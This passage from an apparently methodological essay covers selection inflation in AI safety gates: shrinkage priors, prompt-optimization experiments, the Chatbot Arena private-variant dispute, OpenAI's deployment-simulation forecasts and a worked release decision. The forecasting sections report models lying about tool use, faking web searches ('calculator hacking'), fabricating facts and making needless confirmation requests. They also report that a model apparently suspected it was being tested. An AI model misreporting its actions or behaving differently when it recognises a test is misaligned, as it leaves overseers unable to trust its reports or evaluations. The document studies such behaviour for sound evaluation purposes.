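Mudd and colleagues prove the general result, provided that each candidate's true value and score are drawn together and selection then keeps or discards the pair. This condition holds when each candidate takes the gate once, but not when a developer tests the same model until it passes. In the running example with unlimited attempts, passing scores average 3.09%, and shrinking raises that average to about 4.0%, still below the true average of 5%.

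Counting every attempt corrects for repeated attempts. Suppose an unchanged model takes three fresh batteries of 300 prompts and gives two unsafe answers on the first, one on the second and none on the third. With the middle beta prior, the estimated rate of unsafe answers is 0.2% from the last result alone, but (1 + 3)/(200 + 900), or 0.36%, from all three.

Even with one attempt per candidate, the argument needs the right prior. A "flat" prior, which treats all true rates as equally likely, in effect assumes that candidates differ enormously, although it sounds neutral. The weight w then rises to 1 and the estimate returns to the raw 2.84%, with all of its inflation. García Rasines makes the same point in the lecture notes *Selective Inference*: such a prior does little harm without selection, but with selection it amounts to a strong assumption that luck hardly mattered.

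Even a prior that looks vague is a strong assumption. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, estimates that it might take dozens, hundreds or even thousands of true drug effects to learn as much as one assumes by choosing a single bell-curve prior. Dawid, who never suggested choosing priors casually, wrote in a comment on *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013) that after selection, sensitivity to the prior "can be enormously inflated".

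Both sides are therefore partly right. If the prior is correct, the shrunken score needs no further correction for selection. But developers have to estimate the prior, and selection makes any error in that estimate more harmful.

Meta's experiments show that an imperfect prior can still help. Mudd and colleagues used the first results of 167 online experiments to predict the results when the company repeated them. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by about 12% compared with using the raw results. It shrank the real winners too much, because a few of the tested changes had much larger effects than a bell curve allows. A hybrid method that shrinks extreme results less reduced the error by 21%. In the running example, ordinary shrinkage would turn a score of 1% into 3%, while the hybrid would give about 1.8%. The smaller correction is fairer to an exceptional model but removes less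 of the luck from a lucky model's score.

### Whether a new model belongs with its predecessors

A developer may object that its new model had better safety training than earlier ones, so their average is irrelevant. Sometimes this will be true, and shrinkage will then make a safe model look worse than it is. But a new model may also be able to do more than any model on record, and so have more ways to fail, in which case shrinkage may make it look safer than it is.

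The next table shows the estimated true rate for a model with a measured rate of 2.84%, under four assumptions about the group of candidates it belongs to. The third column shows the chance that the true rate is below 4%.

| Assumed average and spread of true rates | Estimate, 475 prompts | Chance of being below 4% | Estimate, 1,900 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like its predecessors: 5%, spread 1 point | 3.9% | 55% | 3.3% |
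| Safer generation: 3%, spread 1 point | 2.9% | 94% | 2.9% |
| Less safe generation: 7%, spread 1 point | 4.9% | 10% | 3.7% |
| Hard to compare: 5%, spread 2 points | 3.3% | 79% | 3.0% |

With 475 prompts, the choice of comparison group could easily determine whether the model is released, but with 1,900 prompts all four estimates are below 4%. Testing on more prompts is therefore the most direct way to resolve a disagreement about the prior.

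The scores can rule out some assumptions. If candidates' true rates averaged 7% with a spread of one percentage point, fewer than 2 in 1,000 candidates would score 2.84% or lower on 475 prompts. That row would be hard to believe unless the developer had tested hundreds of candidates.

A larger record of past models is often less relevant to the model being tested. In *Lifting the Winner's Curse*, van Zwet (2022) used 45,955 randomised trials to estimate how much to shrink medical results, a record no AI developer can match. But van Zwet points out that applying this estimate to a single trial means ignoring everything that distinguishes it from the others. A company that uses its record of every model it has tested faces the same problem, but if it includes only closely similar models, it may have just five entries.

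Other checkpoints of the new model can help, because they show whether the whole generation is safer. Senn adds a level to the prior, in which each drug belongs to a class with its own unknown average. The same structure fits checkpoints within a generation. Suppose that past generations averaged 5%, that generation averages vary by about one point, and that checkpoints within a generation vary by half a point. A developer tests ten checkpoints of the new model, and one scores 2.84%. The estimate for that checkpoint is 3.1% if the ten average 3%, and 4.6% if they average 5%.

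Because an easy battery would flatter all ten checkpoints at once, some of them should take a different set of prompts.

The developer should also choose the comparison group before seeing the score. Otherwise, staff could try several groups and keep the one that gives the lowest failure rate, which would introduce the winner's curse into the correction.

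## How inflation and its corrections behaved in experiments with AI systems

Researchers have tested the formulas and corrections on AI systems whose true performance they could measure separately. These experiments measured how accurate answers were or which answers people preferred, not safety. They can show whether selection inflates scores as the formulas predict and whether the corrections work, but not how large the inflation is at any developer's safety gate.

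### Models that rewrote their own instructions

Hu and Tang had small Qwen language models improve their own instructions over 20 rounds. In each round, the model read its current instruction, a description of the task and four past mistakes, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. A program scored each version on the same battery of questions every round and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Another 600 questions, which were never used to choose an instruction, gave a close estimate of the true accuracy.

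The main study had a written plan that fixed the hypotheses in advance, and eight runs for each battery size in each setting. The tasks were sorting questions by the type of answer required, sorting bank customers' messages by purpose, and solving school maths problems. In the table, inflation is the final battery score minus the accuracy on the 600 held-out questions, and the true gain is the improvement on those 600. All figures are in percentage points.

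| Model size and task | Inflation with 16, 64 and 256 questions | True gain with 16, 64 and 256 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, question types | 17.3, 8.0, 1.4 | 13.7, 18.5, 24.2 |
| 7 billion parameters, question types | 16.6, 5.4, 1.3 | 14.0, 19.8, 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, bank messages | 13.2, 5.3, 2.7 | −0.6, 0.0, −0.5 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, maths | 19.6, 12.2, 4.9 | 1.5, −1.1, 3.1 |

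Final scores were therefore too high by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On the bank messages, the 16-question score rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell slightly, so all of the apparent improvement was due to luck.

With 16 questions, average inflation grew from 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 in the last ten, after adjusting for how easy each battery was for the starting instruction. With 256 questions, it was 1.7 points in the last ten rounds, an eighth as much. Using 16 times as many questions cuts the noise to a quarter. The formula for choosing the best of several candidates then implies that inflation falls by a factor of 4 if the candidates are equally good, and by up to 16 if they differ by far more than the noise. The observed factor of 8 is within that range, although the formula describes a single choice on fresh questions.

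The problem persisted when a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from an instruction that already worked well. With 16 questions, the loops' own scores suggested average gains of 14.8 points on question types and 11.7 on bank messages, but the true changes were −1.5 and +0.2.

### Where the formula predicted the size and where it missed

Hu and Tang first checked the bell-curve formula's estimate of reliability. They drew small batteries from the held-out questions, picked the top scorer in each round, and measured how much of its lead over the round's average remained on the other questions. With 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the lead remained, depending on the setting. Across nine settings and several battery sizes, the formula's estimate of this share was off by about 6 percentage points on average.

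The formula overestimated the test's reliability when a few rewrites performed disastrously. A very bad rewrite widens the spread of true performance, so the test seems good at separating candidates even if it can barely separate the better ones. A developer whose data include one terrible checkpoint could make the same mistake and shrink the other checkpoints' scores too little.

The next check used changes that the loops accepted in their first round, before anyone had reused the battery. Hu and Tang took the average and spread of true effects from earlier runs rather than fitting them to the results they were predicting.

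| Questions in the battery | Observed overstatement of the gain | Predicted for the best of four that also beats the current instruction | Predicted for the best of four alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Each accepted change had been selected twice, because it had to be the best of four and also beat the current instruction. With 16 questions, a calculation that ignored the second selection would have missed a third of the overstatement. The same problem arises when a developer picks the best of several checkpoints and then requires it to reach a pass mark.

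At 16 questions, the prediction is close on average but has large errors in individual settings. For the smaller model, the observed figure was 1.9 points against a predicted 5.9 on question types, and 12.9 against a predicted 7.0 on bank messages. Each of these settings had only four to six accepted changes, so chance may explain part of these gaps.

The formula also overpredicted in later rounds. With 16 questions, the measured gain from replacing an already selected instruction was 5.2 points too high on average, while the formula predicted 9.7. One likely reason is that the current instruction had won partly by luck, so a new version had to beat an inflated score. Hu and Tang call this "lock-in", but did not isolate it as the cause. A developer that replaces its best checkpoint only when another beats it on the same battery could likewise keep a checkpoint with a lucky score for a long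 time.

The formula predicted too small an overstatement for GEPA, a published program that searches for better instructions. In one comparison with 16 questions, GEPA's scores suggested a gain of 45.0 points when the true gain was 18.5, an overstatement of 26.5 points. The formula predicted 14.1. GEPA uses the same questions to decide which candidates to keep and develop further, and the formula doesn't count that earlier selection. For MIPROv2, another such program, the formula predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points in a setting where it was actually 5.5. Candidates there often had tied scores, which the formula's bell curve doesn't allow for.

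### Correcting the reported gain

Hu and Tang then compared ways to estimate how much an instruction had improved after 19 rounds. One was shrinkage, using reliability estimated from the loop's own scores. Another was an audit, which scored the starting and current instructions on questions that had not influenced any choice. The typical error in the table is the root mean square error, which gives large errors extra weight.

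| Estimate of the gain | Average error, 16-question battery | Typical error, 16-question battery | Average error, 256-question battery | Typical error, 256-question battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | +10.8 | 15.5 | +1.8 | 4.7 |
| Shrinkage | +0.7 | 10.7 | −1.4 | 5.3 |
| Audit of 16 questions | 0.0 | 10.7 | +0.1 | 12.3 |
| Audit of 64 questions | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| Audit of 128 questions | −0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 5.1 |

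With the 16-question battery, shrinkage removed nearly all of the overstatement on average, but the corrected gain was still up to 8.5 points too low in some settings and up to 5.8 points too high in others. Shrinkage removed too much on question types, where the first rewrites were large, real improvements. It removed too little on the other tasks because successive versions shared some of the same luck on the reused battery, and comparing candidates with one another can't detect luck they all share.

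The 64-question audit did detect that shared luck. It required 128 extra answers, a tenth of the number the loop used to choose among candidates, and removed the average error. A single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points, roughly the average true gain. Hu and Tang calculate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred audit questions.

With the 256-question battery, the uncorrected gain had a smaller typical error than any of the audits, because selection had inflated it only slightly and the small audits added noise. A small fresh test works well for correcting a badly inflated score, but it can be less accurate than the original score if that score came from a much larger battery.

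### Stricter rules for accepting a change

It seems natural to go further and accept only changes that survive a correction. Hu and Tang tried three such rules:

- **Significance test:** accept the best candidate only if its lead over the current instruction is statistically significant at the 5% level.
- **Select-then-confirm:** choose the best candidate on one half of the battery, and accept it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half.
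- **Bayesian gate:** accept a candidate only if its measured gain is positive and remains so after shrinkage, with the prior taken from earlier runs.

None of the corrections reliably beat simple acceptance over whole runs. With 16 questions, true accuracy ended an average of 2.1 points lower with the Bayesian gate than with simple acceptance, and 1.6 points lower with select-then-confirm (standard errors 1.1 and 1.2). These differences could be due to chance, but they give no sign of a benefit. The significance test clearly hurt results on question types because it rejected too many real improvements, cutting the smaller model's true gain from 13.7 points to 6.3 and the larger model's from 14.0 to 1.8.

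With 16 questions, select-then-confirm still produced final scores that were 10 to 18 points too high, because the loop reused both halves of the battery to make decisions in every round.

The rules looked better when Hu and Tang examined single decisions on fresh questions. With 16 questions, simple acceptance lowered true accuracy by 0.47 points per decision, while the Bayesian gate raised it by 0.28. But the gate did better mainly because it accepted fewer changes, in 8% of decisions compared with 44% for simple acceptance. About 59% of the changes it accepted were harmful, almost the same as with simple acceptance. Most rewrites after the first round made the instruction worse, so a rule could do well just by accepting fewer of them.

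### Why a better estimate may not improve the choice

If all the candidates took the same tests and have the same prior, shrinkage moves each score towards the average by the same proportion, so their order stays the same and the same candidate wins. Auditing the winner doesn't change the choice either, because the audit happens after the choice is made.

Shrinkage can change the ranking of candidates tested on different numbers of prompts. In the running example, suppose one checkpoint fails 2.5% of 200 prompts and another fails 2.8% of 2,000. The first looks safer, but its score is much noisier. After shrinkage, the estimated failure rates are about 4.3% for the first and 3.2% for the second.

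Correction also matters when the decision depends on a fixed limit. If a developer will release a model only if it fails less than 3.5% of the time, correcting its failure rate from 2.84% to 3.92% should stop the release, even if it is still the best model available.

To choose better among candidates, a developer usually needs more information before choosing. On question types, a larger battery reduced inflation and led to better instructions. But with a fixed budget, a larger battery leaves less for trying new candidates. GEPA's true gain on question types was about the same with 16 questions (18.5 points) as with 256 (19.0), because the smaller battery let it try about 91 candidates instead of 9. A test can therefore be good enough for searching but too noisy for reporting the result.

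In one small comparison with 64 questions, Hu and Tang found that the search produced a true gain of 14.4 points with a new battery of questions each round and 21.3 points with a reused one. The runs with new batteries accepted twice as many changes, perhaps because the current instruction did not keep a lucky score that made it harder to replace. The comparison had only three runs of each kind, and the runs with new batteries also had fewer valid candidates, so it is weak evidence for reusing a battery.

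### What SIREN estimates

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN, their repeated-split reporting method, on 11 open models answering multiple-choice questions in maths and law. For each model, an automated search tried different prompts on 100 questions and produced a shortlist of 6 or 10 configurations. The team used two search methods and four computing budgets, which made 176 cases.

SIREN then split a separate pool of more than 1,100 questions in half ten times, each time using one half to weight the configurations and the other to measure them. It randomly reweighted the questions 2,000 times to get a confidence interval without repeating the search.

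The results appear to strongly favour SIREN. The best configuration's raw score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value on average, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's estimate was within about 0.2 points of it. The raw score correctly indicated whether the search had beaten the default prompt in 109 of the 176 cases, compared with 167 for SIREN.

However, the reference value was the expected score of a configuration picked at random using SIREN's weights. Those weights make a configuration that scores 40% only about 1.05 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 35%, so the reference value is close to the shortlist's average score. If the winner really is better than average, its score therefore counts as overstated.

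In a further analysis, Zhang and colleagues compared each method's estimate with fresh-data performance under that method's own rule for choosing a configuration. The average error was 0.22 points for the raw winning score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both gave the right direction in 165 of 176 cases. Most of SIREN's apparent advantage came from the choice of reference, so the experiment is poor evidence that SIREN estimates a chosen model's performance more accurately than the raw score does.

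SIREN's intervals are a more useful contribution because they account for uncertainty about which configuration the process will favour. In simulations with nearly tied candidates, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so in as few as 89.8% of cases when only the top candidate was selected, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% when SIREN's smooth weights were used.

### The dispute over private testing on Chatbot Arena

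A public dispute about Chatbot Arena also stems from confusion between real differences and luck. On this website, people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using Bradley–Terry, a statistical method that estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. A model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win about 64% of the votes between them, ignoring ties.

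*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies tested many private variants of a model and published only the score of the one they preferred. It identified 27 variants that Meta tested on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. The paper also simulated choosing the best variant, and it gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

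They also submitted real models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059.

The site's operators disputed the size of the effect. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts it at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and argues that it disappears as new votes arrive. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, says their simulation used identical submissions. It criticises the original simulation for mixing chance errors in the scores with real differences between variants, and argues that helping a company find its best variant is part of a benchmark's purpose.

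The assumption about how much the variants really differ decides the dispute. The next table applies the best-of-several formula to 20 variants. Noise of 5 points roughly matches the operators' figure of 11 points for 50 identical submissions, and noise of 11 points matches the margins of error in the experiment with identical copies. A real spread of 26 points produces roughly the 50-point gain in the original simulation.

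| Noise in each score | Real spread between variants | Winner's lead over the average variant | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 5 | 26 | 49 | 48 | 2 |
| 11 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| 11 | 26 | 53 | 45 | 8 |

Both sides could therefore be right about their own simulations. Testing 20 variants can raise a company's published score by 50 points if the variants differ a lot, but most of that gain is then real. If the variants are identical, the gain is much smaller and entirely due to luck. Singh and colleagues are right that selection biases the winning score upwards, but the operators are also right that a 50- or 100-point gain does not measure that bias.

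The real submissions do not show how much a company's variants usually differ. The identical copies scored 17 points apart, which is unremarkable because each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. The 38-point gap between the different versions is a little over two standard errors, which suggests a real difference, but it comes from only one pair.

A model's real lead on the leaderboard may also come from training that fits it to that kind of test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's additional training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. LMArena objected that this benchmark has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters.

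If a company tested more than 10 variants at once, the operators plan to label a score "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes after release. Pooling those votes with the old ones would remove only part of the inflation caused by luck. If a variant's score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, adding 2,000 new votes would reduce the error to about 7 points on average.

Singh and colleagues asked the site to publish the scores of all private variants, which would let readers estimate how much the variants really differ and how much of the winner's lead is luck.

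## Comparing the estimate with behaviour after release

A corrected failure rate is still a prediction. The developer can check it by recording it before release and then counting how often the released model misbehaves. This is like comparing a drug's phase II and phase III results, because it compares an early estimate with a later, larger measurement of the same product. If a developer's predictions are repeatedly too low, its gates may be producing inflated safety scores.

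The developer has to record the forecast before anyone sees the outcome, just as it fixes the rules of a confirmation test in advance. Observing a model in real use is more like monitoring a drug after approval than running a phase III trial, because nobody controls who uses the model or what they ask.

### What has to stay fixed

Comparing the estimate with behaviour after release means little unless the developer uses the same categories of failure, the same grader, and the same population of users and requests for both.

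OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast in April that about 56 in 100,000 answers from the model would break the company's harassment policy. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, about a sixth of the earlier rate, but OpenAI had changed its forecasting method in between. When it applied the new method to both models, it found no significant change in harassment. The change in method also prevented OpenAI from fairly checking its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use.

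Grading errors cause similar problems. On a set of difficult prompts about hate, 86.8% of GPT-5.5's answers were graded safe, down from 94.3% for its predecessor. OpenAI traced the low score to translation requests that its policy allows. A developer that corrects such an error has to regrade both the forecast and the outcome.

A change in what people ask can raise the failure rate of an unchanged model. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 0.1% of ordinary requests and 5% of requests about drugs. If drug requests grow from 1% to 3% of use, the overall rate rises from about 0.15% to 0.25%.

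The forecast and the outcome must also cover the same safeguards. OpenAI forecast how often the model alone would give unsafe answers, so it expected lower rates in actual use, where other filters also stop such answers.

### How OpenAI simulated a release

The most detailed public test of such forecasts comes from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The team, at OpenAI, worked in five steps:

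1. Pick random points in recent conversations where a user has just sent a message to the current model, and discard everything after that message.
2. Have the candidate model write the next answer.
3. Run an automated audit of the new answers to look for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for each category and count the flagged answers. The share flagged is the forecast.
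5. If the company releases the model, apply the same graders to its real conversations.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The team tracked 20 categories, including hate, sexual content and lying about tool use. The study excluded business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results cover only part of the models' use.

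For GPT-5.4, the team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered its main forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

The team compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumed that each rate would match the previous model's. The other used Challenging Prompts, a test built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For each category, the team fitted a line relating three earlier models' test results to their rates in use, and used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate from its test result.

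### How well the forecasts did

The table shows eight of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, as flagged answers per 100,000.

| Category | "No change" forecast | Simulation forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
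| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation's forecast for this behaviour was about 21 times too low, its largest error for GPT-5.4.

Across all three releases, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the "no change" forecast.

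The team's main statistical test scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts. The simulation beat the "no change" forecast in 11 of 20 categories but scored slightly worse on average, so the study did not support the team's hypothesis that simulation would be more accurate. This result depends heavily on a few common categories. Excluding the fabricated-facts category would have given the simulation the better average score.

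Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had a smaller error than a "no change" forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation, because a "no change" forecast must be wrong by at least that factor in those categories. A developer also can't know beforehand which rates will change. Eight of the 20 simulation forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's observed rate by at least a factor of 1.5, and only five of those were in the right direction. The other three, for harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, were for a fall when the rate rose.

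Comparing one simulation with another can cancel some of this error. The simulated harassment rate was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Both figures were far too low, but the actual rate also changed little between the two models. OpenAI used this kind of comparison for GPT-5.6.

The simulation did better against Challenging Prompts, with more accurate rates in 6 of 9 categories. A difference this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time if neither method were better. However, the team corrected its data after seeing the outcomes. Williams and colleagues published both versions and report that, before the corrections, the simulation was more accurate in 8 of 9 categories.

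In the 13 cases where a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were for extremism. None of the models had given unsafe answers in that category of the test, so it could not predict a direction.

Tests built from past failures are also subject to selection. They overrepresent the weaknesses of earlier models, so a new model can do better on them without being safer in general. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar point about a test of resistance to attack. OpenAI expected older models to score worse on it because the prompts had been designed to defeat them.

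Forecasts for a fixed list of categories can miss a new kind of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team found that its audit would have caught it before release. For GPT-5.4, the team looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations and found none. That one success with calculator hacking is weak evidence that the audit catches everything that occurs at least ten times, but if it does, a new kind of misbehaviour more common than about 3 in 100,000 conversations is unlikely.

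Outsiders can use public data to make rougher forecasts. When the team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, its forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when it used recent private data.

### Which way the forecasts missed

Twelve of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were too low, seven were too high and one matched the observed rate. If errors were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 36% of the time.

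But the forecasts that were too low missed by more. Observed rates were on average about 1.5 times the forecasts (geometric mean), or about 1.3 times excluding calculator hacking. The paper also reports nine content categories for the two earlier releases, and 12 of those 18 forecasts were too low. The forecasts therefore tend to make models look safer than they are, but not consistently.

### Why the study does not isolate selection

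Selection would also make forecasts too low, but it can't explain these errors, because none of the forecasts could have helped choose a model. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.4 when the team made the April forecasts, and the forecasts for the two earlier models were retrospective.

The largest errors are also too big to be explained by chance. The simulation had roughly 200,000 answers. At a true rate of 35.2 per 100,000, that many answers would include about 70 cases of calculator hacking, but the forecast corresponds to about three.

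Williams and colleagues attribute the largest errors mainly to imperfect simulation. To check this, they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations and compared the results with its observed rates. Because the model and the requests were the same, large gaps suggested a problem with the simulation. They then compared this replay with one using GPT-5.2's conversations to measure the effect of changed requests. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main fault was that the replay generated answers with different software from the live service, and they have since fixed this.

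Errors of this size could easily hide the effect of selection. In the running example, because of selection, the true failure rate of passing models is about 1.4 times their measured rate, a smaller gap than the study's median error.

The Challenging Prompts results are more relevant to selection, because OpenAI uses that test in launch decisions. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low in seven of nine categories, as we would expect from selection effects. But the simulation forecasts, which were not used to select models, were too low in six of the same nine, so something else may have caused both patterns. The forecasts were also fragile because each line was fitted to only three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers on the test, which led to a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, compared with an observed rate of 11.4.

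To measure selection, the developer would need forecasts that had influenced a release. It could then replay the released model on a new random sample from the same pool of old conversations. Both samples would use the same simulation and type of request, so if the new results were worse on average over many releases, the original forecasts were probably favourable by luck.

Better simulations would make the effect easier to see. By July 2026, OpenAI had reported a median simulation error of 1.2 for disallowed content. Agents remain harder to simulate because they act on files and networks that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model use live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools.

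In one such simulation, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour on 54,218 staff coding tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI found signs that Astra suspected it was being tested in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 0.76% of the original runs, which came from a mix of models. If Astra later behaved worse in real use, this suspicion could be another reason. The method also replays only the last stage of a task, although OpenAI has argued elsewhere that tests should match the length of real tasks.

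### Separating selection from changed use

A developer can separate these causes by saving the exact version it released and measuring it in several ways with the same grader. In this invented example, the figures for real use cover only the kinds of request in the gate's battery, and count the model's answers before any filter blocks them. The first three rows follow the running example, with half of the noise coming from the choice of prompts.

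| Measurement of the released version | Unsafe answers | Likely reason for the rise from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Original gate score | 2.8% | |
| Gate's battery, run again | 3.4% | Luck in the model's answers or their grading |
| Fresh battery of the same kind | 3.9% | Luck in the choice of prompts, or fitting to them |
| Real requests, first month | 4.5% | Requests unlike the test, or a model that recognised the test |
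| Real requests, sixth month | 5.5% | Changed use |

If the fresh battery agrees with real use and both show worse behaviour than the gate score, selection or fitting is the likely problem. If the fresh battery agrees with the gate score and only real use is worse, the developer should look at how real requests differ from those in the test.

The last row assumes that the model has not changed. To check, the developer can replay requests from both months through the saved version. If that version does equally well on both, a later update to the model or its instructions may have caused the rise. Rates can change a lot even without a new release. In the OpenAI study, the typical variation within one model's time in use was greater than the typical change from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of that variation.

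One release doesn't provide enough evidence to measure the effect of selection. In the running example, the developer would need about 13 released models, each retested on 475 fresh prompts, for an 80% chance of detecting the average inflation of 1.08 points. With 2,900 fresh prompts per model, it would need about seven models.

### Models that never reach users

Checks after release cover only the models that passed. They cannot show that a gate wrongly rejected a safe model, because nobody sees how that model would have behaved in use. The next table applies the running example, with its pass mark of 3.59%, to 1,000 candidates.

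| Gate result | True rate meets the pass mark | True rate is above it |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 52 | 107 |
| Failed | 27 | 814 |

If the developer released every model that passed, it could eventually learn about the 107 that should have failed, but it would never learn about the 27 it wrongly rejected. Those 27 are a third of all the candidates that truly met the standard.

Looking only at released models also makes the gate seem less informative than it is. The correlation between the gate score and a score on a fresh battery of the same size is 0.50 among all the candidates but 0.25 among those that passed, because their gate scores are so similar. A developer that saw only the lower figure might discard a useful test.

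Testing some rejected models would fill both gaps. The developer should choose them at random from all the failures, because scores of candidates that failed narrowly change differently on a retest from those of the rest. A candidate that scored 4% has an expected true rate of 4.5%, so it will probably do worse on a retest, while one that scored 7% will probably do better. The failures as a group average 5.4% at the gate and 5.2% on fresh prompts. The improvement is small because this gate rejects most candidates, so bad luck adds little to the failures' average score.

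The developer can also replay real conversations through the rejected models, without showing users the answers, to see whether the gate rejected models that would have done well in ordinary use. But it can check these simulations against real behaviour only for models it released, so it would have to assume that the simulations are equally accurate for the models it rejected.

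## A worked release decision, from first gate to published estimate

The developer, the model and the test results in this example are invented. The numbers continue the running example, in which past candidates' true failure rates average 5% with a standard deviation of one percentage point.

### Setting the rule before testing

The developer wants a true failure rate of at most 3.6%. No finite test can guarantee that, so the developer also has to decide how sure to be. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, describes similar rules for drugs, under which a trial succeeds if the probability that the true effect exceeds a threshold is above a set level. One way to choose the level is to weigh the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one.

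Kaur gives a version of this rule for AI tests. Let L be the harm from releasing an unsafe model divided by the harm from needlessly delaying a safe one. Release is the better choice when the odds that the model is unsafe are no higher than 1 to L. This developer sets L at 10, so it will release a model only if the chance that it meets the requirement is at least 10 in 11, or about 91%.

### From the gate score to the decision

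Twelve checkpoints take the 475-prompt battery, and a checkpoint passes if it gives at most 17 unsafe answers. One passes, with 14. The other eleven give between 19 and 33, with an average of 25. The average unsafe-answer rate across all twelve is 5.1%, close to the developer's past rate, so there is no sign that this generation is unusually safe or that the battery was easy.

**Step 1: shrink the gate score.**

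- Measured rate: 14/475 = 2.95%
- Noise: √(0.05 × 0.95/475) = 1.0 point
- Weight on the measured rate: 1²/(1² + 1²) = 0.5
- Shrunken estimate: 0.5 × 2.95 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.97%
- Standard deviation of that estimate: √(1² × 1²/(1² + 1²)) = 0.71 points

The requirement is (3.97 − 3.6)/0.71 = 0.53 standard deviations below the estimate, so there is about a 30% chance that the model meets it. Taking 2.95% at face value, with its ordinary margin of error, would have put the chance at about 80%.

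**Step 2: run the held-out test.** The checkpoint that passed gives 78 unsafe answers to 1,900 held-out prompts.

- Measured rate: 78/1,900 = 4.11%
- Noise: √(0.0411 × 0.9589/1,900) = 0.455 points

**Step 3: combine the two estimates.** Each gets a weight of one over its variance.

- Weights: 1/0.71² = 2.0 for the shrunken gate score and 1/0.455² = 4.83 for the held-out score
- Combined estimate: (2.0 × 3.97 + 4.83 × 4.11)/6.83 = 4.07%
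- Standard deviation: 1/√6.83 = 0.383 points
- 95% interval: 4.07 ± 1.96 × 0.383, or 3.3% to 4.8%

The requirement is now 1.22 standard deviations below the estimate, which leaves an 11% chance that the model meets it.

A calculation based on counts gives almost the same answer. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, use a method of this kind to judge whether software can land an aircraft safely. Here, the record of past candidates counts as 474 imaginary answers, 23.7 of them unsafe. Adding the 2,375 real answers, 92 of them unsafe, gives an unsafe rate of 115.7/2,849, or 4.06%. The candidate has about a 10% chance of meeting the requirement.

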